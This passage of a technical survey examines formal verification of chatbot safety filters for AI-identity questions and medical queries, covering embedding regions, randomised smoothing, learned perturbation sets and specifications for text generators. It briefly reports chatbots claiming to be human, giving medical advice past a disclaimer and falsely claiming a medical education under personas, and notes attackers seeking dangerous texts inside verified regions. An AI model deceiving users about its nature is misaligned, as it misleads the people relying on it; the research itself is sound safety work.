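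For an "allow" label, low coverage is mostly a nuisance, but a single intruder can be a security hole. If an attacker finds a dangerous text whose embedding lies in the region, the certificate guarantees that N will accept it. Encoders make such texts easier to find by placing reversals of meaning close to the original, as with instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug. If a region verified as safe contains both instructions, N will accept both.

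"Allow" regions are also harder to define. Identity questions have something in common with one another, as do medical questions, but the opposite class in each dataset is everything else, which Casadio and colleagues note is not one coherent category. A designer would need separate regions for many harmless topics and would have to audit each region for dangerous sentences.

A system could allow only messages that fall in verified regions and send everything else to a person or a fixed reply. This removes the danger from sentences outside the regions, but it also makes N redundant, because the membership check alone determines how each message is handled. Safety then depends entirely on the regions containing no intruders.

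### Guarantees for the whole model

Randomised smoothing labels a text by a vote over the model's answers to many random variants of it. The permitted changes are defined on the text itself, so the guarantee doesn't depend on where the encoder places sentences in the embedding space. Two similar texts produce many of the same variants, so their votes can't differ much. Suppose that at least 90% of a text's possible variants would receive label c, and that replacing the text with any permitted alternative shifts at most 30% of the probability to other variants. Then c still gets at least 60% of the vote for every alternative, so the label can't change.

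This covers the encoder and the classifier together, and a program can decide whether a given text is a permitted alternative. But the 90% is an estimate from a finite sample, so a certificate can be wrong. The studies that Casadio and colleagues list use between 5,000 and 30,050 random variants and allow a failure probability of 0.1% to 5%, though elsewhere they give 0.01% as typical for probabilistic verification. At 5%, up to 50 in 1,000 attempts could on average produce a false certificate. Each certificate also takes thousands of runs of a large model, while a proof about a region covers every sentence in it at once.

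The listed methods certify changes to words or characters, so they have the same limits as synonym lists. They don't cover free rephrasing, and they can certify the wrong label when a substitute alters the meaning.

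## Two safety filters: AI disclosure and medical questions

Both filters in the experiments of Casadio and colleagues screen a chatbot's incoming messages for ones it shouldn't answer freely. The first detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine, where a false answer could be unlawful, and the second detects medical questions, where a wrong answer could injure someone.

### What disclosure laws ask for

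In 2018, California passed a law against bots that mislead people about their artificial identity in commercial transactions or to influence a vote. Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, cite this law as one reason for studying how chatbots respond when a user asks what they are. In January 2021, they put 100 phrasings of the question to Google Assistant and Amazon Alexa. Google Assistant confirmed that it wasn't human in 35 cases. Alexa did so in 15, but only two of those answers were clear.

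Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, instead requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The original timetable applied this duty from August 2026. A notice at the start of a conversation can largely meet this duty, and the system doesn't need to recognise any question to show it. A filter matters more under a rule against misleading people, because a chatbot that fails to recognise a question about whether it is an AI may claim to be human.

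### The disclosure data

Gros and colleagues generated their questions from a grammar, a set of rules for combining phrases. In their simplest example, two openings ("are you a", "am i talking to a") and six nouns give 12 questions. The full grammar has over 150 rules for questions about identity and can produce more than 100,000 strings. To find phrasings they hadn't thought of, they surveyed 34 people and used about 390 of the replies to extend the grammar.

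They also wanted negative examples that a filter could easily misclassify as positive. A filter that looks for the word "robot" would wrongly flag "Do you like robots?", and one that looks for "are you a" would wrongly flag "are you a doctor?" They took 1,360 of the 3,400 negative sentences from existing collections of conversations, choosing ones that shared words with the positive examples. Another 680 were random sentences from the same collections.

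The dataset has 2,720 positive sentences, for which it is clearly appropriate to reply that the system isn't human. Another 680 sentences are labelled ambiguous because it is unclear whether that reply is appropriate. "Are you a nice person?" is positive, but "are you a nice robot?" is ambiguous, because the user may already know that it is a robot. "If you are human, tell me your shoe size" is also ambiguous. "Do you have feelings?" is negative, because confirming that the system is a machine wouldn't fully answer it. The labelling guide distinguishes over 35 categories, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that people could reasonably disagree about them.

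Casadio and colleagues merged the ambiguous sentences into the positive class, on the principle of "better be safe than sorry". This produces two classes of 3,400 sentences each, but disclosure may be an odd reply to a fifth of the positive class, such as "You are a nice person". A certificate for a region around that sentence proves that the filter will treat the compliment as a question about identity.

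The merger also makes measured precision, the share of flagged messages that should be flagged, higher than it would be under the original labels. Gros and colleagues gave a classifier a quarter of a point for flagging an ambiguous sentence, while the merged labels give it a full point.

One of their experiments is directly relevant to the choice between lists and regions. They used the grammar itself as a classifier that flags any sentence it can produce. It was perfect on the main test set because the same grammar had produced the questions. They then asked another 31 people to be creative and collected 370 new sentences. The grammar, in effect a list of 100,000 strings, recognised only 47.6% of the positive ones. A classifier based on BERT recognised 93.7%, although it misclassified some simple variants, such as "r u an machine", with high confidence. The new sentences would test the coverage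 of regions better than the rule-based edits do.

### The medical data

In *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, Abercrombie and Rieser (2022) collected 1,417 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask doctors for advice, and 1,500 from randomly selected Reddit posts. They used only the post titles, because people tend to address chatbots in short sentences. An advanced nurse practitioner from the Scottish public health system graded the questions as non-medical, non-serious, serious or critical.

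These grades help set a risk level on a scale adapted from the World Economic Forum. Giving general information about a non-serious problem is level I, and diagnosing or treating a critical one is level IV. A developer could limit a general assistant to level I and allow a specialist system higher levels. DialoGPT, a research chatbot of the time, gave 34 replies at level III and four at level IV.

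A BERT classifier separated medical from other questions with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.97, but across five test runs it underrated the severity of all 75 serious and all 15 critical cases. The nurse had marked one of these, "Feeling I might faint at any moment, dizzyness, lightheadedness", as critical, but the classifier labeled it non-serious.

Casadio and colleagues merged the three medical grades into one class because serious and critical questions were scarce. The merger makes the labels more reliable, since the combined labels of three crowd workers agreed better with the nurse on whether a question was medical (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86) than on how serious it was (0.58). It also removes the distinction the dataset was built to draw. A certificate can show that the filter recognises a question as medical, but the system behind the filter still has to tell a sprained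 ankle from a heart attack. Abercrombie and Rieser point out that withholding information, normally the safest response, may be the wrong one in an emergency.

Casadio and colleagues suggest building a new dataset of only serious and critical questions and verifying a filter around those. Only about 13% of the medical cases in the five test runs had either grade, so the new dataset would need many more such examples than the present data contain.

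The remaining task is probably easier than recognising questions about identity. The non-medical examples are random posts, so a filter can do well by recognising the topic. The data has no counterpart to "are you a doctor?", which resembles the positive class but doesn't belong to it. This may partly explain why the audit for intruders found none in the medical regions. Abercrombie and Rieser warn against assuming that a system trained on their data will work well in the real world. Chatbot users may ask more urgent first-aid questions than Reddit posters, and all the posts date from before March 2022.

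### Asking a chatbot to police itself

Instructing the chatbot directly is simpler than adding a separate filter. Casadio and colleagues instructed Vicuna-13b to reply only "I am a large language model" to any question about its agency, and otherwise to answer normally. In a similar prompt, they told it to say that it wasn't authorised to give medical advice. A program then searched the replies for the required sentence.

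| Data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot identity | 51.67% | 58.35% | 54.81% |
| Medical | 58.95% | 70.22% | 64.09% |

The prompted chatbot had a lower F1 on both datasets than a filter that flags every message would have. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Flagging every message gives a recall of 100% and, when half the messages belong to the positive class, a precision of 50%, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5, or about 67%. On the medical data, where slightly fewer than half the questions are medical, it would be about 65%.

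Even these scores may overstate how well Vicuna did. The program counted several replies as successes even though they gave explicit medical advice after the required disclaimer. In at least five replies, Vicuna claimed to be human. About 40% of the answers were empty because of technical errors, and Casadio and colleagues excluded them. The experiment also gives little evidence of how well a current model would follow the same instruction.

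### Trained filters with three encoders

The trained filters did much better. The table gives their results on unaltered test sentences before and after robust training, along with the share of regions that Marabou verified. Precision and recall after training are for unfiltered variants. First filtering the variants by cosine similarity changes precision by at most three percentage points and recall by less than one.

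| Data and encoder | Precision: before / after | Recall: before / after | Regions verified: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Sentence-BERT, 22 million | 95.68% / 84.97% | 91.29% / 98.63% | 2.56% / 15.92% |
| Chatbot, GPT-based, 1.3 billion | 96.20% / 63.03% | 87.25% / 99.80% | 0.34% / 11.27% |
| Chatbot, GPT-based, 2.7 billion | 96.74% / 60.18% | 87.29% / 99.80% | 0.35% / 11.63% |
| Medical, Sentence-BERT, 22 million | 95.23% / 93.35% | 93.25% / 97.36% | 58.71% / 70.61% |
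| Medical, GPT-based, 1.3 billion | 91.93% / 84.41% | 88.11% / 96.27% | 11.02% / 20.19% |
| Medical, GPT-based, 2.7 billion | 93.25% / 86.03% | 89.29% / 96.56% | 13.44% / 24.92% |

These figures use the usual definitions of precision and recall rather than the swapped ones in the paper's footnote, because in the main text higher recall means fewer false negatives.

The disclosure test set contains 510 positive sentences, including the ambiguous ones, and 510 negative ones. Before robust training, the filter with the largest encoder missed about 65 of the positive sentences and wrongly flagged 15 of the negative ones as questions about whether it is a machine. After robust training, it missed one positive sentence and wrongly flagged about 337 negative ones, or two-thirds of them.

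Everyday messages would probably cause fewer false alarms, because many of the negative sentences in the test set were picked to be confusing. But questions about identity are also much rarer in everyday use than in the test set. If one message in 1,000 asks about identity, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every correct alarm.

Robust training helped with Sentence-BERT, raising recall on altered chatbot questions from 71.86% to 94.66% and F1 from 81.74% to 87.45%. With the largest encoder, F1 on altered questions fell from 80.66% to 73.50%. Lowering a filter's decision threshold also trades precision for recall, without retraining. A fair test of robust training would lower the original filter's threshold until its recall matches that of the robustly trained filter, then compare their precision.

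### A filter that always says "yes"

The filters lost precision because of how they were trained. Casadio and colleagues drew regions only around positive sentences, so a filter is trained to answer "yes" at every worst point that the search finds. The negative sentences still appear in the ordinary training data, but only as single points. A filter can reduce its training loss across all the regions by moving its boundary outwards, and the only penalty comes from the negative sentences it would then get wrong.

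The effect is probably strongest with the GPT-based encoders because their boxes are larger. Their volumes are 52 to 55 orders of magnitude greater than those of the Sentence-BERT boxes, which in 30 dimensions means sides about 50 to 70 times as long. Part of the difference in volume may only reflect the different scales of the encoders' vectors, so it doesn't show how much more text the boxes contain.

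Taken to its limit, this training would produce a filter that answers "yes" to everything, so every proof about a positive region would succeed. Its certified coverage would be as high as the regions allow, and its recall would be perfect. Its precision would be only 50%, and among the measures reported for the disclosure filter, only those that count false alarms, such as precision and F1, would clearly show the problem. The robustly trained filter with the largest encoder has a precision of 60.18%, much closer to 50% than to the 96.74% it started with. Even so, Marabou verified fewer than 12% of its regions.

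The medical filter with Sentence-BERT had a much better trade-off. Verification rose by about 12 percentage points, while precision fell by two. The share of non-medical questions it wrongly flagged rose from roughly 4% to 7%.

Verifying some negative regions as well would make the problem visible in the proofs themselves. The negative class has no common meaning, but a box around one sentence and its paraphrases doesn't need one. One could draw such boxes around "are you a doctor?" and other difficult negatives and require the answer "no". If W₊ and W₋ are the verification rates for the two kinds of region, then

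balanced verification rate = (W₊ + W₋) / 2.

A filter that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however the regions are drawn.

### The safeNLP benchmark

In their ANTONIO paper, Casadio and colleagues hoped to bring language problems into the verification competitions, and in 2024 they contributed the first such benchmark, safeNLP. It has 1,080 queries of 20 seconds each, which add up to exactly six hours, the most that the 2024 and 2025 competition rules allowed for one benchmark. The number of queries therefore reflects the time limit. The original study had far more boxes, with 3,400 for the chatbot questions and 989 for the medical ones.

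At least five of the eight tools in the 2024 competition, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and CORA, took part in safeNLP, according to their descriptions in the report by Brix and colleagues. The scores measure how well these tools work, so a high score is not necessarily a good result for the filter. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a tool earns ten points for either proving that a property holds or finding a counterexample. It earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

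Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool proves the property for 300 of the 1,080 instances and finds counterexamples for another 700. It has solved 93% of the benchmark, but the filters have passed only 28% of the checks. The published score for each benchmark makes this even harder to see, because the organisers scale it so that the best tool always gets 100. Assessing the filters therefore requires counting proofs and counterexamples separately.

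The two kinds of result also differ in reliability. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, so a confirmed one lies in the box and gets the wrong label, although there may be no sentence that produces it. They do not check a claim that the property holds in this way, and it is shown to be wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Brix and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which Marabou gave unsound results on a benchmark of image transformers, because an outside solver reported that no counterexample existed where one was expected. The safeNLP networks are much simpler, so the same fault is less likely there.

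Even a sound "holds" result for a positive region shows only that the filter outputs "yes" throughout the box. A filter that always outputs "yes" would get the same result, and the competition score doesn't account for precision.

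## Perturbation sets learned by generative models

Boxes, hulls and zonotopes have a fixed kind of shape, and each is built only from variants of a single sentence. Another approach is to train a network to produce the variants and define the perturbation set as everything it can produce. This idea comes from work on images, where a change in weather or lighting is as hard to define mathematically as a paraphrase.

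Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start from pairs (x, x̃) of an original and a changed version of it. They train a generator g that takes x and a list of numbers z, the latent code, and returns a changed version of x. The learned set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The codes fill an ordinary ball, but g can map that ball to a complicated set. For example, g might add fog to a photograph when given one code and blur the photograph when given another.

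For text, the pairs would be sentences and their paraphrases, written by people or by a prompted model. A generator could learn from thousands of questions how adding "please" moves an embedding, then apply this to a question for which nobody wrote a variant, which a box can't do. Experiments on images give some evidence that generators can transfer changes between examples this way. Wong and Kolter trained one generator on handwritten digits with an unlimited supply of random changes, and another with a single changed copy per digit. The second generator's set approximated new changes just as well.

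### Training the generator

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The posterior network receives both x and x̃ and returns a mean μ(x, x̃) and a spread σ(x, x̃) for the latent code.
- The prior network receives only x and returns μ(x) and σ(x).
- The generator g receives x and a code, and predicts x̃.

The training loss has two parts. The squared error of the prediction makes the code describe the change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the posterior network's distribution differs from the prior network's, keeps the codes of real changes in the region that the prior network predicts from x alone.

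The final set doesn't need the posterior network. It uses codes z = μ(x) + uσ(x) with ‖u‖ ≤ ε. The ball of u is the same for every x, and the prior network shifts it by μ(x) and scales it by σ(x).

### Two properties and a missing third

Wong and Kolter require two properties of a learned set. The "necessary subset" property holds for a pair (x, x̃) if S(x) contains a point within a small distance δ of x̃. The "sufficient likelihood" property holds if codes drawn at random from the ball give x̃ a high enough probability. They want the first property for defending against attacks, where a missed change is dangerous, and the second for generating extra training data.

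They prove that a well-trained autoencoder has both. The first proof is short. Suppose that codes from the posterior network give an average squared error of e for some pair, and take a ball that contains half of the probability of these codes. If every code in the ball had an error above 2e, the average would exceed e. At least one code in the ball therefore has an error of at most 2e. The KL term limits how far that code can be from the prior network's centre. In general, there is a code with

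‖u‖ ≤ Br + √K and squared error ≤ e/(1 − α),

where r is the radius of a ball containing a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, K bounds the KL term, and B approaches 1 as K approaches 0. The second theorem bounds the average error over the ball, but its bound is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with K and r.

Neither theorem limits the error at the worst point in the set. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a spike of height a over a base of width 2/a². Its area is 1/a, so with a = 100 the average error is below 0.01 while the largest is 100. They add that a large worst-case distance isn't always a fault, since a digit rotated to the left is far from the same digit rotated to the right and both are valid. For paraphrases, however, the spike could be "Am I a robot?", produced by a tiny part of the ball around "Are you a robot?" Training would hardly penalise this error,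 and random samples would rarely include it.

### Choosing the radius

The radius comes from held-out pairs (x₁, x̃₁), …, (x_n, x̃_n):

ε = max over i of ‖(μ(x_i, x̃_i) − μ(x_i)) / σ(x_i)‖.

The learned set uses the smallest ball in latent space that contains the mean code of each of n held-out pairs. If the pairs are independent draws, the code of one more pair falls outside the ball with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). Epsilon-cubes have no comparable rule for choosing their size.

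The drawback is that a single extreme pair sets the radius for every example. In the experiment with corrupted photographs, the radius was 28, but three-quarters of the codes had a length below 10.2. The latent space has about 500 coordinates, so increasing the radius from 10.2 to 28 to include the remaining quarter of the codes multiplies the ball's volume by more than 10²⁰⁰.

Wong and Kolter prefer a ball that is too large to one that is too small, because a small ball could leave out possible attacks. With text, the most distant "paraphrase" may be a bad rephrasing, and a single one could enlarge the set for every question. Using the 95th percentile of distances instead of the maximum would reduce this risk, but would also exclude some unusual, genuine paraphrases.

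### Results on images

Wong and Kolter tested three kinds of change: rotating, resizing and shifting digits; adding 12 kinds of corruption, such as snow, blur and compression, to small photographs; and lighting scenes in 25 ways. The errors below are mean squared differences from a real changed image, averaged over the test set.

| Set | Radius | Closest point in the set | Average point | Farthest point found |
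|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Corrupted photographs | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

In the model for photographs, a ball of radius 5 contains the codes for all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out those for frost, fog, snow and two other corruptions. A certificate for a small radius can therefore cover some kinds of change completely. If a text generator's codes separated kinds of change in a similar way, a small ball might cover all typing errors and no free rephrasing.

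They then used the set to train photograph classifiers. The last three columns give accuracy under a search for the worst code within each radius. The radii are the lengths below which 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes fall.

| Training | Corrupted test images | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.0% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corrupted images added | 87.7% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
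| Random images from the learned set added | 90.5% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst images from the learned set | 90.3% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training on random samples from the learned set helped more than training on the real corruptions used to learn it, even on ordinary corrupted images. Searching for the worst code during training helped further at the largest radius. For labelling materials under varied lighting, the same search raised worst-case accuracy at the full radius to 35.4%, from 27.1% with training on the real photographs.

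Those figures come from attacks. To obtain guarantees, Wong and Kolter applied randomised smoothing to the latent codes. At the largest noise level, they certified 39.4% of photographs at radius 3.9 and none at radius 10.2.

### Generator and classifier as one network

A deterministic proof is also possible, because a generator is a network too. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) connect the generator's output to the classifier's input and verify the combined network f(g(z, x)). The verifier then has the usual task of checking whether every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ leads to the right label.

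The original x is fixed within each proof, so it doesn't add any inputs. If the generator's first layer computes Az + Cx + b, then Cx + b is a constant that one can calculate in advance, and so are μ(x) and σ(x).

Combining the generator and classifier into one network can make a proof succeed where it would fail for a box around the generator's outputs. For example, suppose the generator maps a number z between −1 and 1 to the point (z, |z|), so its outputs form a V in the plane. The classifier accepts a point when x₂ − x₁ + 0.1 is positive. The smallest box around the V contains (1, 0), where the score is −0.9, so a proof for the box fails. In the combined network, the score is |z| − z + 0.1, which is never below 0.1, so the proof succeeds. The V also excludes some points in its convex hull, such as (0, 1).

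Image generators usually end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, for every pixel value, but most verifiers are built for functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines. If the verifier then finds a counterexample that isn't on the real curve, they add a bound with two straight segments that excludes it, and try again. For one pair of networks tested on sheared digits, this raised the average radius they could certify from 0.139 to 0.157 and the time from 8 to 84 seconds.

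They tested the first 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change, allowing 20 minutes per proof. The table gives the number certified:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These counts are hard to interpret without knowing what share of real changes each radius covers. Wong and Kolter needed a radius of 14 to include all their held-out changes to digits. The generators differ, so their radii aren't directly comparable, but a proof at 0.1 may cover only slight changes.

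Proofs revealed a difference between two classifiers that sampling had missed. One was trained for invariance across conditions and the other on adversarial images. Their accuracy on generated digits was almost the same, at 78.7% and 79.5%, but the share certified at δ = 0.1 was 37.0% for the first and 73.8% for the second.

Larger generators can be verified if the set of codes is simpler. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) verify only a line segment between two codes, such as those of a photograph of a face and its mirror image, where the images along the segment show the head turning. Each layer bends the segment into a chain of shorter ones, and the program replaces some of these with boxes to limit their number. The generator and classifier together had nearly 100,000 units. For one face, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes the classifier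 detects stayed the same throughout the turn. Methods based on convex shapes proved nothing in their comparisons, because such shapes include the meaningless average of the two end images.

The program can also bound the share of a segment on which a property holds. When the change was an added moustache, the classifier's prediction for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later verifier, GenProve, that offers both kinds of guarantee.

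Other work changes the network or the latent space to make proofs easier. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM-Based Specifications*, add an invertible encoding layer to the network so that it can be verified against changes in pose, viewpoint and occlusion. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) treats each kind of change as a direction in latent space, and identifies independence and continuity as the properties that make such a space suitable for proofs. All these certificates are for images.

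### Close to the set is not in the set

The necessary subset property has a limitation that matters more for proofs than for training. It guarantees that S(x) contains a point near the real changed image, but not the image itself, and a proof about S(x) covers only points in S(x). A classifier could therefore pass the proof and still fail on the real image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average error of 0.005 for photographs corresponds to about 0.07 per value, which is 18 times the radius of 1/255 in the competition benchmark.

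One can close the gap by proving the property for every

g(z, x) + e, with each coordinate of e between −δ and δ,

and measuring on held-out pairs how often x̃ has this form. This is the same repair as thickening a convex hull, and the need for it is similar. A generator with ten latent coordinates and 30 outputs produces a curved sheet with no volume, so a new embedding would lie on it only by coincidence.

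A thickened set contains a cube of radius δ around each of its points, so the results with epsilon-cubes indicate how accurate a generator of chatbot questions would have to be. Verifiers could certify most cubes with a radius of 0.005 but almost none with a radius of 0.05. Without robust training, δ would therefore probably have to be well below 0.05, and the generator would have to predict all 30 coordinates of an unseen paraphrase to within δ. Testing whether any generator can do this would take little compute, since it doesn't require a verifier.

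### When the output is words

At each step, a text generator's decoder normally scores every word in its vocabulary and picks the one with the highest score. If "robot" scores 1 + z and "machine" scores 1 − z, the output jumps from "machine" to "robot" as z rises past 0. This jump breaks the continuity that the image methods rely on.

If the decoder always takes the top word and stops after a fixed number of words, the ball of codes produces only finitely many sentences, and every point in the set corresponds to actual text. A verifier that could bound the decoder's scores over the whole ball could rule out most words at each step. If three words remained possible at each of ten steps, at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sentences would be left. Running the full encoder and classifier on all of them would give a complete proof that covers the encoder too. But each chosen word affects the scores for the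 next one, so the number of cases grows quickly, and ten options per step would leave up to ten billion sentences. The decoder would also have to be small enough to verify.

The decoder can also turn its scores into probabilities and pass on a weighted average of the word vectors, say 60% "robot" and 40% "machine", instead of choosing one word. This average changes continuously with the scores, and Wu and colleagues point out that their method extends to softmax, the function that computes such probabilities. But the deployed system receives the vector for "robot", which may not be among the averages the verifier checked. A proof would have to include the vector of every word that could score highest. That brings back the word boxes of the substitution methods, with a decoder in place of the synonym list.

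The simplest option is to generate sentence embeddings instead of sentences. The training pairs become (E(s), E(t)) for a sentence s and its paraphrase t, and g produces a vector for the small classifier N. The verifier checks N(g(z, E(s))). With ten latent coordinates and one hidden layer of 128 units in each network, the combined network would have ten inputs and 256 hidden units, which is small enough for the verifiers that Casadio and colleagues used. The output of g needs no sigmoids because embedding coordinates aren't limited to the range of pixel values.

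If g is linear in z, so that g(z, x) = c + Gz, and z ranges over a cube, the set is a zonotope, one of the earlier shapes. Here, training on many sentences determines the zonotope's generators, which can vary with x. A nonlinear g can make the set curved. The embedding gap remains, and the proof still doesn't cover the encoder.

### Sentence spaces with decoders

Some sentence encoders come with a decoder that turns their vectors back into text. *SONAR* (2023) presents one for speech and text in many languages, with freely available encoders and text decoders. According to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), its text encoder covers 200 languages, has 24 layers and averages the token vectors into one vector of 1,024 numbers. During training, the decoder had to translate and reproduce sentences, while another loss term pulled the vectors of translations together.

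With an encoder E and a decoder D, one could define the set as all D(E(s) + z) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. This needs no paraphrase pairs, but without them no training has fitted the ball to the directions that preserve meaning. The two training aims also conflict. Matching translations should bring together sentences that share no words, which a paraphrase set needs. Reproducing the input requires "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a machine?" to have different vectors, so that the decoder can reproduce each one. It also requires "I can come" and "I can't come" to have different vectors, but a small difference is enough. One would have to run the same tests as for any other encoder to find out whether paraphrases lie closer together than reversals in this space.

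Another weakness of a text autoencoder trained from scratch is that a strong decoder can predict most words from the preceding ones and learn to ignore the code. Every z then gives much the same sentence, and proofs become easy because the set contains almost no variation. The KL term doesn't prevent this, since it is lowest when the code carries no information.

A decoder could still be useful outside the proof. One could train a paraphrase generator on SONAR vectors, verify a small classifier on the generator's outputs, and decode any counterexample to see roughly what it represents. The SONAR decoder was trained together with the encoder, unlike a separately trained embedding inverter, but its output would need the same check.

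Randomised smoothing avoids the continuity problem because it only has to run the model. A system could encode a message t, add random noise to E(t), decode the results and take a vote on their labels. A certificate of radius R then covers every message whose vector lies within R of E(t), even if the classifier is far too large to verify. Wong and Kolter drew 10,000 samples for each certificate.

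In so many dimensions, however, the noise has to be much larger than the certified change. With their settings, the certified radius is at most about 3.2 times the noise level σ, while noise in 1,024 coordinates has a typical length of 32σ. The vote would therefore be taken over sentences roughly ten times as far away as any the certificate covers, and these are unlikely to be paraphrases. Wong and Kolter suspect a similar cause for their failure at radius 10.2. They give the typical noise length as 23, which fits σ = 1, but at the level they used, σ = 3.19, it would be about 71, far outside the learned ball of radius 28.

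Another problem with smoothing over a conditional generator is that the certificate applies to a vote over variants of the original x, but a deployed system receives only x̃ and would have to vote over variants of that. The two votes are guaranteed to match only if making one change after another is the same as adding their codes, which is true of shifting an image but may not be true of a learned generator.

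### Measuring the two errors

Like a box, a learned set can contain intruders and miss paraphrases.

Missed paraphrases are the easier error to measure. For a held-out pair of embeddings, one searches the ball for the code whose output is closest to E(t), as Wong and Kolter do for images with projected gradient descent. The set covers t if that output is within the thickness δ of E(t). With a decoder that chooses words, the set covers t if some code makes each word of t the top choice after the preceding ones. Finding either kind of code proves that t is covered, but the search can miss one that exists, so the measured coverage is a lower bound.

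The held-out pairs should come from a different source than the training pairs. A generator trained on Vicuna's rephrasings and tested on more of them could score well and still miss the questions that the 31 people in Gros and colleagues' study invented. Wong and Kolter ran a comparable check on their classifiers with three corruptions absent from training. The classifier trained on the worst images scored 89.9% on these, almost the same as on the corruptions used in training.

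To check for unwanted sentences, one can sample codes, decode them and have people judge the results. If the set consists of decoded sentences, every sample belongs to it, whereas an audit of a box has to discard most of its samples. The rule of 3/n for n clean samples applies here too, with the same limit, because sampling could miss a spike like the one in Wong and Kolter's example. Their worst-case measure, the distance to the farthest point in the set, doesn't help with text because a faithful rewrite can be farther from the original sentence than a negation is. It would be better to search for codes whose sentences a separate entailment model rejects, and have a person judge those sentences.

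Failed proofs already provide some of this evidence. Wu and colleagues recommend inspecting each counterexample to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If the classifier rejects a generated sentence and people agree that the sentence isn't a paraphrase, the generator needs correcting. A successful proof yields no counterexample, so inspection will miss any sentence that the generator and the classifier both get wrong.

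## Input and output sets for models that generate text

Boxes, hulls and learned sets all describe inputs. A claim about a classifier needs only an input set, because the required output is a single label. A model that generates text can answer "Are you a robot?" with "Yes", "I'm an AI model" or "No human here, just software", all of which are true. A claim about such a model therefore also needs a set of acceptable answers.

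### The specification

Let X be the set of prompts that count as the same request, M(p) the model's answer to prompt p, and Y(p) the set of acceptable answers to p. The claim to prove is

for every p in X, P(M(p) ∈ Y(p)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Models usually pick each token at random from a computed distribution, so one prompt can produce many answers. δ is the highest failure rate allowed for any phrasing in X. With δ = 0.01, the model must give an acceptable answer to each phrasing at least 99% of the time.

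The output set Y has to depend on the prompt. The input set X should include both "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?", and a model that replies "Yes" answers the first question truthfully but lies in answer to the second.

A weaker claim requires the same probability only on average over prompts p drawn from a distribution D. Suppose a model always gives a true answer for 99 of 100 equally likely phrasings and always gives a false one for the last. It satisfies the weaker claim with δ = 0.01 but fails the stronger one for every δ below 1. The average still limits how common bad prompts are. If the average failure rate is 1%, at most a tenth of the prompts drawn from D can have a failure rate of 10% or more, but anyone who wants a false answer can look for those prompts.

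Some researchers compare a model's answers with each other instead of with a fixed set. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, uses one relation for equivalent inputs and another for equivalent outputs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also sets separate conditions for reworded questions and reworded answers. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures consistency as the share of k paraphrases that receive the most common answer when the model always picks the most likely token. Faghih and colleagues found considerable inconsistency of this kind in 13 models.

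Checking that a model's answers are consistent can't replace checking them against the output set Y, because a model that claims to be human every time is perfectly consistent. A truthful model could score badly on consistency if a program compares its answers as strings, since it should answer "Yes" to some phrasings and "No" to others.

### Prompts that count as the same request

Every member of a written list is a real prompt, so the only doubt is whether it means the same as the others. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) shows one way to screen such a list. One model rewrote each of 285 prompts, and two other models judged whether the rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints of the task. Either judge could reject a rewrite, and 262 passed. The researchers read 50 paraphrases and found no changes in meaning, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

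For disclosure, which inputs belong in X depends partly on where the acceptable outputs, Y, are clear. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) limits its positive class to direct questions, such as "Are you an AI?", that require no further inference. *RealityTest* (2026), which compares 17 text models and 6 speech models using over 1.7 million graded responses, also restricts its main analyses to direct questions. It is harder to say how a model should answer indirect questions.

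The prompt also includes the developer's instructions. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models under assigned professions. Some falsely claimed to have attended medical school when asked how they had acquired their knowledge. A model that disclosed it was an AI under one persona did not necessarily do so under another, so a claim about the question alone omits instructions that affect the answer.

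A distribution can cover more combinations than anyone could list. *Lumos* (2025) is a programming language for describing such distributions and drawing independent prompts from them. A Lumos program can also add random prefixes, or a paraphrase generator can supply the wording. Every draw is a real prompt, but it may not be a faithful paraphrase or resemble what users type. If the distribution D differs from the users' distribution by a total variation distance of t, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than t, the guaranteed average falls by up to t.

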